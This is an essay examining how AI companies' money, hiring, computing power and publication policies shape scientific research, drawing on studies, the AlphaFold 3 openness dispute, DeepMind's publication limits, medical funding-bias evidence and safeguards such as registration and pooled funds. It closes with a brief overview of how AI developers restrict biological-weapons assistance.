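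Even the citation gap is easy to exaggerate. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit money. But their threshold for "highly cited" was each group's own h-index, which was 570 citations for the company-funded papers and 893 for the others. They also write that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but that figure is a correlation of 0.133, which must be squared to give the share of variation. The correct share is under 2%. The analysis also can't show that company funding leads to more citations, because companies may pick researchers whose papers would have done well anyway.

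The worry that companies narrow AI research predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) identified the AI papers among 1.84 million arXiv articles and used software to sort them into several hundred topics. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how different the topics were from one another. On most of their measures, variety grew quickly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017, while the number of papers kept growing rapidly.

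Company papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on every measure. They concentrated on subjects such as product recommendations, online advertising and getting better performance from graphics chips. University researchers did relatively more on medical scans, healthcare and the law and ethics of AI. But MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. When Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each one published, company research was still usually narrower, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference.

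Klinger and colleagues feared that the field was committing itself too early to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that lies behind today's models. In hindsight the bet looks very good, since deep learning produced both AlphaFold and the mathematical proofs of 2026. But some of the older ideas turned out to be useful too. Automated reasoning was one of a group of mostly logic-based topics whose share of AI research was shrinking, and mathematicians now use Lean, which comes from that tradition, to check what the models produce. (Lean began at Microsoft, so a company helped to keep the older tradition going.)

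### The same researcher on two teams

It is hard to tell whether companies change research or just hire people with different interests. To separate the two, Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, identified 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time. Yue then compared the papers each one wrote with company colleagues to those they wrote with university colleagues in the same year.

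At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of this gap disappeared when Yue compared papers by the same person, which means companies had mainly hired people who were already highly cited. But a citation advantage of 12% to 44%, depending on the method, remained after adjusting for differences between fields.

Researchers also did more work on computing, engineering and language with company colleagues, and less on medicine, biochemistry and physics. In 2018, for example, Joelle Pineau, who worked at both McGill University and Facebook, wrote with industry colleagues about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through rewards. With university colleagues, Pineau wrote about adapting cancer treatment in mice, controlling a smart wheelchair and the ethics of chatbots.

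Yue explains the higher citations and the change of topic with a single model, which a small invented example can illustrate. A researcher has two ideas:

- A medical idea is worth 10 to science and 2 to the company.
- A language idea is worth 8 to science and 9 to the company.

With a university team, the researcher picks the medical idea and science gains 10. With a company team, the researcher picks the language idea, and nobody pursues the medical one. The language idea is worth 8 without the company's resources, but the company's chips, data and engineers make the result 1.5 times as valuable, so science gains 12. In this example, science gains more from the company team whenever the company's resources multiply the value of the language idea by more than 10/8, or 1.25.

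If one idea is best for both science and the company, researchers get the extra resources without giving up a better idea. The model therefore predicts that company involvement will help most among the very best papers, and Yue found that it made a paper 54% more likely to be among the 5% most cited.

This is the best evidence that companies can help basic science and that they redirect it. It comes closer to showing causation than the other comparisons of company and university papers, because the researcher's talent and general interests are the same on both sides. However, a researcher may save the ideas that need thousands of chips for the company team, and those ideas may be the most likely to attract citations anyway. The results also come from papers published before 2017. Yue expects the benefit to be smaller in biology and chemistry, where company resources, such as the ability to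 run clinical trials, are less useful for basic research.

### Hiring the researchers

Salaries affect which questions are studied more gradually. A company hires a promising scientist for far more than a university can pay and then has a large say in what the scientist works on. The university also loses a teacher, so students may never learn about the questions the scientist used to study.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%.

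The pay gap between industry and universities has widened among the highest earners. The best-paid 1% in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, at 2015 prices. The pay of their university counterparts rose from $301,000 to $392,000. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a Schneier on Security essay that first appeared in Nature in 2026, mentions a more recent reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

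*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studies how companies find these people, using data from a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Papers with similar scores are often accepted in some cases and rejected in others, so authors who narrowly missed acceptance are a reasonable guide to what would have happened to the successful authors if their papers had been rejected. After adjusting for remaining differences between the two groups, the study estimates that an accepted paper raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about three percentage points after a year, and by between 4.5 and 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was strongest for students and young researchers on temporary contracts.

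This is good evidence that publishing causes people to move to companies. The evidence on what they do afterwards is weaker. Miserocchi and colleagues followed people who joined the six companies and people who took permanent-track university jobs. Five years later, the company group was publishing about 57% fewer papers a year, relative to the university group. Akcigit and colleagues found a similar drop of about 65% three years after a move out of academia, along with a sharp rise in patents. Both teams compared only people who had changed jobs, since those who move may be more ambitious than those who stay. But someone who is tired of writing papers may choose a company for that reason, so the move may not have caused all of the drop.

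Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves cost the public about 1,050 AI papers a year and almost 2,000 in other areas of computer science, though the companies may have done some of this research without publishing it. People who joined the companies became more likely to write highly cited AI papers and less likely to write highly cited papers in other areas. Some of the largest falls were in databases, robotics, computer security and the study of how people use computers. In robotics and security, the public benefits from having experts who do not work for the companies that sell the products.

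*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' work also tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Yue, whose findings appear to contradict this, studied people who had kept their university posts. Researchers with enough bargaining power to hold two jobs can probably also protect the projects they care about, while a new graduate who joins a company full time often can't.

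The essay in Nature argues that universities should raise pay for junior researchers and compete on intellectual freedom and public purpose rather than try to match company salaries. Scott Stern's finding that young biologists accept lower pay for some freedom of research supports this advice up to a point, but probably few people would turn down $250 million for that freedom.

### Controlling computing power and data

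Some questions can't be studied without a frontier model, thousands of chips or a private dataset. Scientists who lack these must either persuade whoever owns them to share, which favours projects the owner likes, or study something smaller. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the American government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone. By 2024, companies were producing 90% of notable AI models. Public spending has grown a good deal since then, notably through the Genesis Mission, but so has the cost of training a leading model.

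The type of support a company offers can influence which questions scientists study, even if the company has no preferences. Computing credits will pay for a model to search a million genetic sequences, but not for an ecologist to spend a summer in a forest. Scientists therefore propose projects that can use the credits, and a programme that is formally open to every field ends up favouring fields that can use a lot of computing.

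Companies' control over access may already be affecting AI safety research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies concentrate on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and making it behave as intended, and pay less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. One innocent explanation is that only the company can easily study an unreleased model. But outside researchers who want to study how people use a model usually need the company's records, which the company can refuse to share.

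Nobody has estimated how many projects scientists drop for lack of computing power or data. Yue found that the citation advantage was larger at companies with bigger research operations, which is some indirect evidence that resources matter. Public datasets let scientists study more questions. The OpenAI Foundation's tumour measurements, for example, should let scientists with no connection to an AI company work on questions they couldn't study before.

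### Tools that suit some problems better than others

A tool can change what scientists study without anyone wanting it to. Suppose a scientist can spend a year on a hard question with little data, worth 2 units to science, or on a question with plenty of data, worth 1. The scientist should choose the hard question. Now suppose AI cuts the work on each data-rich question from a year to three months. The scientist can answer four in a year, worth 4 units altogether, and should switch to those.

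Switching to a popular question at first helps both science and the scientist's career. It becomes a problem if everyone switches, because the fortieth study of a question usually teaches people less than the first. The fortieth study still counts as a paper, so individual scientists may have little reason to return to their earlier questions.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of this effect, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature later accepted. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked it against expert judgment. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

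Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects about 1.4 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that maps papers so that similar ones are close together. In equal-sized samples, papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of the map than papers that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, a sign that people were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work.

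Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists with large laboratories may have adopted AI first, although Hao and colleagues still found the advantages when they compared scientists with similar early careers. A sample of AI papers covers less ground than a sample of other papers, but AI "contracts" science as a whole only if those papers replace work on other topics rather than add to it. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the overall effect must be small so far.

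The clustering itself is probably real, because another study found it using a different method. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that, in most fields, the five most popular topics make up a larger share of AI-based papers than of other papers, by 20 percentage points. Papers that used other research methods were no more concentrated on a few topics than papers that reported no method, so the clustering seems to be specific to AI.

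Hao and colleagues also examined why AI had spread further in some topics than in others. The amount of available data mattered a great deal, while funders' priorities made almost no difference. In the natural sciences, then, tools and data may have steered research more than funders did. But the study covers decades in which AI companies gave scientists very little money, so this could change.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, links the use of AI to more novel combinations of ideas and more citations, especially when researchers adapt AI to their own field. This too is a correlation. Both results can be true, because each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on a few topics.

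AlphaFold is the best example of a tool that broadened research, since it drew biologists towards proteins whose structures nobody had worked out. Hill and Stein's evidence for this is closer to causal than Hao and colleagues' evidence, because DeepMind released predictions for nearly all proteins at once, so biologists' existing interests did not determine which proteins had predictions. AlphaFold broadened research because it supplied missing information, whereas a tool that only analyses existing data is more likely to draw people to topics that already have data.

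The effect may also depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two theoretical papers by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills the gaps between things that people already know. Weak or moderate AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They move into less familiar areas only when AI can bridge wide gaps. Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data is old, including methods from before deep learning, and their results for recent language models are preliminary. Today's models could well have the opposite effect, though nobody has shown that yet.

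### What may be left behind

Hao and colleagues are most worried about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, for which there can never be much data. One example is how life began, since the first living things left almost no trace. Because AI cannot find patterns in observations that nobody has made, Hao and colleagues want AI systems that help scientists observe and experiment as well as analyse. Laboratories run partly by AI could eventually do this, if their owners use them to study unfamiliar questions and not just to repeat standard tests more cheaply.

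AI models improve fastest at tasks that a computer can score during training. It is much easier to score a proof than to score a decision about which conjecture is worth proving, which of two theories to prefer when both fit the evidence equally well, or whether a field measures the right thing. If scientists choose questions that the models are good at, questions without a checkable answer will get a smaller share of their time.

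That prediction is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it yet. Evidence would be difficult to collect because databases record the papers scientists wrote, not the ones they decided not to write. AI could also free up time for harder thinking by taking over routine work.

Some AI company money funds work that drug companies have little reason to pay for, such as Anthropic's muscular dystrophy programmes and the OpenAI Foundation's tests of a shingles vaccine against dementia. AI companies have different incentives, and Anthropic, for example, wants to avoid competing with its customers, which pushes it towards the diseases they ignore. A new type of funder can therefore widen the range of research even when it acts partly out of self-interest.

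But these neglected topics still suit the funder. The muscle diseases have known genetic causes, which give a model a clear target. A rare disease with no known cause would be a harder test of whether AI companies will fund research where their tools are weak.

### Do governments and charities steer any less?

Governments and charities also have priorities for the research they fund, which makes it harder to condemn companies for steering science. Governments pay for the science that they think will bring security, health or jobs, and one of the Genesis Mission's challenges is to design weapons faster. Charities follow the interests of their founders and trustees, and an illness in a billionaire's family can bring a lot of money to research on that disease.

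Tania Babina and colleagues produced some of the best evidence on how company and government money differ. They studied researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding. Private money replaced part of the loss. The affected researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies, but they took out more patents. The lost papers tended to be high quality and the extra patents low quality. Because the cuts had little to do with the individual researchers, this is much closer to causal evidence than a comparison of company-funded and government-funded papers. But the study measures the combined effect of losing public money and partly replacing it with private money, so it does not show that adding company money to a healthy public budget would do harm.

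Governments can also drive scientists away. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) found that barely half of the young American scientists surveyed expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share expecting to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. High salaries at AI companies could explain why fewer expect to stay in academia, but not why fewer expect to stay in the country where most of those companies are.

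In practice, companies and public agencies differ mainly in how they choose what to fund and how easily they can change their minds. Public agencies usually announce their criteria and ask other scientists to judge the proposals. This is slow and tends to favour safe ideas, but rejected applicants know the criteria. A company can fund a strange idea within a week and drop it just as quickly, without explaining either decision.

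Scientists have a better chance of getting a question funded when their funders have different interests, because one may support what another turns down. Money from AI companies adds to that variety as long as it supplements other funding. It adds less when the sources of funding depend on one another. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, for example, is mostly OpenAI stock, and the Genesis Mission required its large teams to include a private partner. A scientist whose question doesn't call for AI would have trouble getting funded by either.

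## What happens to openness and independence?

A company that pays for research also decides how much of it to share. It may publish the paper, data and code together, as academic scientists are supposed to do. It may also delay the paper, publish the results but withhold the code, or announce a result from a model that nobody outside the company can use. AlphaFold is the best case for comparing these choices, because DeepMind released each version on different terms and thousands of biologists noticed the difference.

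### How AlphaFold became less open

DeepMind made the code for AlphaFold2 public on GitHub and helped build a free database of predicted protein structures (MacInChem, *AlphaFold 3 is out but*, 2024). Since early 2022, companies have been able to use the model as freely as universities. Other scientists soon adapted the code to design new proteins and predict how several proteins fit together. According to Isomorphic Labs, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database.

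AlphaFold 3 appeared in Nature in May 2024. It could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including potential drugs, which made it much more valuable to drug designers. This time DeepMind did not publish the code, so scientists could use the program only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day. At that rate, one person would need about five and a half years to run each of the roughly 20,000 human proteins once. The website also accepted only certain small molecules, so a chemist could not test one of the paper's main claims on a new potential drug.

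Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature, had repeatedly asked for the code and never got it. He and nine colleagues protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), which more than 1,000 scientists signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Nature's policy is that authors should make their code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", as ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out.

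Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal allows exceptions after weighing many factors, including biosecurity, and that authors can instead supply pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but can't be run. The letter's signatories replied that turning DeepMind's pseudocode into working software would take months, and that nobody could be sure the result matched the original. DeepMind said the website balanced researchers' access against the company's business interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

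The critics had the better argument about peer review. Nature could have insisted that its reviewers see the code in confidence, which would have done DeepMind little harm. It is harder to say whether DeepMind owed everyone else the code, and the critics accepted in their letter that companies may profit from their inventions.

DeepMind quickly promised to release the code within six months, and released it on 11 November 2024. It also offered academics the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which the code needs to make predictions.

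| Release | What outsiders received | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, 2021 | Code, weights and a database | Anyone, including companies from 2022 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | A website and pseudocode | Non-commercial users |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Code, and weights on request | Non-commercial users, though companies can now use the code |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | A 27-page report | Isomorphic Labs and its partners |

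According to the request form for the weights of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, applicants must belong to a non-commercial organisation, which excludes start-ups, and must not use the model on a company's behalf. They may publish its predictions but may not use them to train a similar model. Every file contains a unique identifier, which would help Google trace a leak. DeepMind aims to answer requests within three working days, so most university biologists will find the arrangement only a small nuisance.

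DeepMind used a similar arrangement for AlphaGenome, a model of how DNA controls the activity of genes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) is more generous because it lets scientists pass the weights on to other non-commercial groups. But Google can end a user's access at any time, and the user must then delete every copy. A laboratory that lost access could no longer rerun its own published analysis.

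Other scientists responded to the restrictions by rebuilding AlphaFold 3. Before the end of 2024, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an equivalent that companies could also use (Ouyang, *Democratizing science*). A consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University followed with OpenFold3 in October 2025 (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). ByteDance also built an open version (Drug Discovery Online, 2025). Withholding the code delayed other scientists by months rather than years, but many spent those months redoing work DeepMind had already done.

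The copies do not match AlphaFold 3 at everything. On one difficult antibody test, Isomorphic reports that its newer system, IsoDDE, made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. Those figures imply that AlphaFold 3 succeeded more than eight times as often as Boltz-2. That gap is too large to ignore, even though Isomorphic chose the test.

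IsoDDE is also the least open of these systems. AlQuraishi calls it a major advance but complains in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* that "we know nothing of the details." Outsiders cannot tell whether Isomorphic did better because of its methods or its private data from drug companies. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz-2, doubts that the private data were essential. If he is right, academics can hope to catch up with better methods, but otherwise they may need data that drug companies will not give them.

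Those who signed the protest letter had said that AlphaFold 3's level of disclosure would suit "an announcement on a company website". Isomorphic announced IsoDDE on its website, without claiming a journal's authority for it. This is more honest than publishing a paper that nobody can check, but scientists learn less from it. Journals that insist on full release may get fewer papers from companies, which is a real drawback, but a journal that waives its rules for a famous company loses some of the trust that makes its papers worth reading.

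Openness has also protected biologists from DeepMind's changing priorities. The company has broken up the AlphaFold team, as Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, though it says many of the moves happened more than a year before the news came out in mid-2026. The AlphaFold database and website are still running, and the field can carry on without the team because outsiders had already reproduced and extended much of the work. Biohub, for example, released an open model, ESMFold2, and a protein atlas in May 2026 (Biohub, 2026).

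### What DeepMind's researchers may publish and say

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, now had to wait six months before publication, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether.

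Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces an extract in which one researcher says, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which became Google's most serious competitor in years. Few spillovers can have cost a company more, and Google's managers would understandably want to avoid another.

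According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the new process tells researchers early what they will be able to publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both sides may be right, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that competitors would most like to read.

The reported rules apply mainly to generative AI, so biologists lose less than AI researchers do. For example, DeepMind released AlphaGenome's weights after the rules came in. But AlphaFold borrowed ideas from the transformer, and biologists could miss out on the next such idea if a company delays publishing it.

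DeepMind does not appear to have relaxed these rules since. The most recent dispute, in November 2026, is over what its staff may say. Employees in London told the Washington Post that they had important information about AI but could not share it, because most of them had signed contracts that forbid criticism of the company. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, says dozens of them had discussed the clause in a group created for that purpose. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes the clauses as legally binding, though it is unclear whether Google could enforce them in court. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says that it does not hold former employees to the clause and that recruits now sign a different contract. Staff with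 the old contracts want theirs changed too.

These clauses matter to science because employees are often the only people who know which results a company left out. A scientist who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet even if the company would never bring one.

### Results from models that nobody else can use

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

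An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space. The rotation of a globe is an operator, and every point on the globe's axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry, here to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point alone and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

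An internal Anthropic model that nobody outside the company can use found the argument. The proof is just as certain, because a formal version has passed computer proof checkers, and a mathematician who doubts it can rerun the check without needing anything from Anthropic.

Secrecy about the model leaves other questions open, such as how many times it failed before proving the theorem and how much help people gave it. The answers matter for judging how capable the model is, but a mathematician can use the theorem without them.

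Most scientific results are harder to separate from the model that produced them.

| Result from a private model | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Every step | How the model found it |
| A designed protein with a published sequence | Whether it works, by making it | How many other designs failed |
| A predicted protein structure | Whether it agrees with an experiment | Predictions that nobody has tested |
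| 100,000 medical records sorted into categories | A sample, if they can see the records | The rest of the sorting |
| The model's score on the company's own test | Very little | The score and the choice of test |

Unreported failed attempts are a bigger problem in statistics than in mathematics, where a proof is correct even if a model failed a thousand times before finding it. Suppose a model analyses a medical dataset in 20 independent ways, looking for a link that does not exist. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding the link by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A company that publishes only the analysis that found a link will mislead its readers, perhaps without meaning to, because an AI agent can run all 20 before anyone looks at the first.

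Companies can reduce the problem by publishing failures and recording everything the model tried. Anthropic did part of this with its protein experiment, so other scientists can make the same proteins and measure them again without access to Claude.

A private model can also be tested fairly without its owner revealing how it works, as in the blind contest that AlphaFold2 won. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, told Randolph that it let DeepMind "genuinely show themselves" whether they had succeeded. Isomorphic's report instead relies partly on public tests with known answers, so readers have to trust that those answers did not influence how the company built or tuned its system.

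*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that universities should do more checking of this kind, since they cannot compete with companies at building models. The suggestion is sensible, but somebody would have to pay for the checking, and academics get much more credit for making a discovery than for confirming someone else's.

### Does the funder's money change the answer?

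Even a fully open study can be biased if its funder wants a particular result. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of company-funded studies with others. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Studies funded by the maker of a drug or device were 27% more likely to find that it worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would.

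Company-funded studies did about as well as other studies on standard checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Some of the gap in results may be innocent, because a company will pay for a large trial only if it already has good reason to think the drug works. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak alternative, measure whatever the drug improves most, or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

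Selective publication made antidepressant trials look far more successful than they were. In 2008 a team led by Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked for the American drug regulator, compared 74 trials in the regulator's files with what medical journals had published. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the figure based on the regulator's judgments was 51%.

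Turner's team could find the missing trials because drug companies must report to a regulator. Technology companies usually have no such duty. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes research on technology more vulnerable than research on drugs. The companies hold the data on how people use their products, decide who may see them, and can run experiments on millions of users without telling anyone. The paper compares this to a situation in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

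Most of their examples come from social media. Researchers in one Meta data-sharing programme waited almost two years for the data. After they had written several papers, the dataset turned out to be missing nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also show that whether a finding counts as significant can depend on the choice of statistical threshold. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. When Meta's researchers studied Facebook's benefits for well-being, they accepted results below 0.1. In a later study with academics, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2020 election were slightly less likely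 to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the team treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being research.

The example shows how easily a company could get the answer it prefers without inventing any data. It doesn't prove bad faith, since correcting for many tests is good practice and the two studies were more than ten years apart.

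A funder can also bias a field by choosing which honest researchers to support. Some drug companies once funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe. Partly because of this funding, those researchers became prominent and their methods spread. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths. This kind of bias can arise without any scientist changing a conclusion, so rules against misconduct will not prevent it.

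### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

A company has much less reason to bias research when it doesn't care what the answer is. DeepMind gains nothing from a protein having one shape rather than another, and if AlphaFold gets the shape wrong, an experiment will eventually expose the mistake. The same goes for most mathematics. Anthropic, for example, would presumably have been just as happy to prove that every operator has an invariant subspace.

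The company does care how good its model looks. Isomorphic says that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases, and it has raised billions of dollars on that product. Companies also paid for or supported several of the main studies of whether AI speeds up science, including OpenAI's survey of its own users. These studies deserve more suspicion than a company's work on proteins. Suspicion can go too far, though, since Google's survey found a much smaller time saving than OpenAI's.

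The comparison with medicine becomes almost exact when an AI company develops its own drugs. If Anthropic tests its treatment for muscular dystrophy in patients, it will have the same reason as any drug company to hope for a good result, but it will also face the same regulators. Research on AI's safety or its effect on jobs has no equivalent regulator, and an unwelcome finding could lead to new laws or lost customers. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, lost her job after refusing to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. A biologist who uses an AI company's free credits is unlikely to face a dispute like this.

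If AI companies mostly fund biologists who are enthusiastic about AI, those biologists will publish more and go on to review other people's papers and grant proposals. Even if each of their results is correct, the field could come to overestimate how useful AI is.

### Which safeguards work?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but the evidence for it is disappointing. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed the authors' declared conflicts of interest to some reviewers at an American journal of emergency medicine and not to others. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, seeing the disclosures made no detectable difference to the reviewers' scores. Doctors do seem to react to disclosures when they read about a finished trial. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, they trusted trials less when a company had paid for them, whether the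 trials were well designed or poor.

Researchers also do not always disclose company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found individual academics who had failed to declare funding from Meta. They also found that Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledge its money, though a count of people and a count of papers are not directly comparable.

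There is better evidence for registration, which means publishing a study's plan before it starts. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Researchers began registering these trials in 2000. Before then, 17 out of 30 showed a significant benefit, and afterwards only 2 out of 25 did. The drop is very large, though other things may have changed too, such as the quality of the treatments the new drugs were compared with.

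Registration works less well when a company already holds the data, because the company can look at the results before deciding which study to register. Registration also cannot stop a company from changing the conditions being studied. While academics were studying Facebook's effects on the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and readers of the first papers did not know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone is measuring the pollution.

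A guaranteed right to publish protects scientists from the most direct kind of interference, a sponsor blocking their paper. In the 1990s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of a thyroid drug worked as well as the sponsor's brand. Her contract required the company's consent to publish. She withdrew the paper from a journal at the last minute, and it did not appear until two years later, in 1997. Such contracts remained common. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues examined 456 clinical trial plans that mentioned a publication agreement, and reported in 2016 that 86% let the company review or block papers. It is reasonable for a company to review a draft for a month or two to remove confidential details, but not to veto publication. Scientists who depend on one company's models may also censor themselves, which a contract does little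 to prevent.

Independent researchers can overturn a false conclusion if they have access to the data. In 2001 a paper funded by the company now called GSK reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated in teenagers. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues later obtained the trial's records and reanalysed them. In 2015 they reported that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had caused serious harm, including more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. One case can't show how often this would happen, but this one is unusually clear because both teams analysed the same trial.

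The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues welcome the law but say it is not yet clear how well it will work. They also want companies to disclose which experiments they have run on people, even if the results stay private. Outsiders could then see how many studies were never published in a journal, as Turner could with the antidepressants.

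In a pooled fund, several funders contribute and an independent body, rather than the company, chooses which researchers get the money. The best example is probably the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied air pollution since 1980 with money from the American government and the motor industry in roughly equal shares. In the late 1990s, industry groups disputed two studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the findings, even though the companies funding the institute would have preferred a different answer.

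The Simons Foundation's effort to assess AI-assisted mathematics resembles a pooled fund, since researchers apply to the foundation and not to OpenAI or Anthropic. Mathematics hardly needs this protection compared with studies of whether AI speeds up science or how it affects jobs. Pooling money from several AI companies would not be enough for those studies, because the companies would all want the same answer. By contrast, the Health Effects Institute's other main funder is a regulator, which had no reason to want car exhaust to look harmless.

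## How should AI-enabled science be governed?

Registration and pooled funds make research more trustworthy, but it can still be dangerous. The problem is worst in biology, where the same skills can produce a treatment or a weapon. To design a virus that carries a healthy gene into a patient's cells, for example, a scientist has to understand how viruses enter cells and get past the immune system. Specialists call research with both beneficial and harmful uses "dual-use." An AI model that gets better at the beneficial uses usually gets better at the harmful ones too, so a company cannot simply leave out the dangerous abilities.

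### How AI companies restrict biological help

Developers became more cautious in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with extra safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent.

Both companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs called classifiers that block conversations resembling weapons work, and investigate suspicious accounts. Some developers also keep risky data out of training. The Arc Institute, for instance, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of DNA. Axios reported in 2026 that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on such data.

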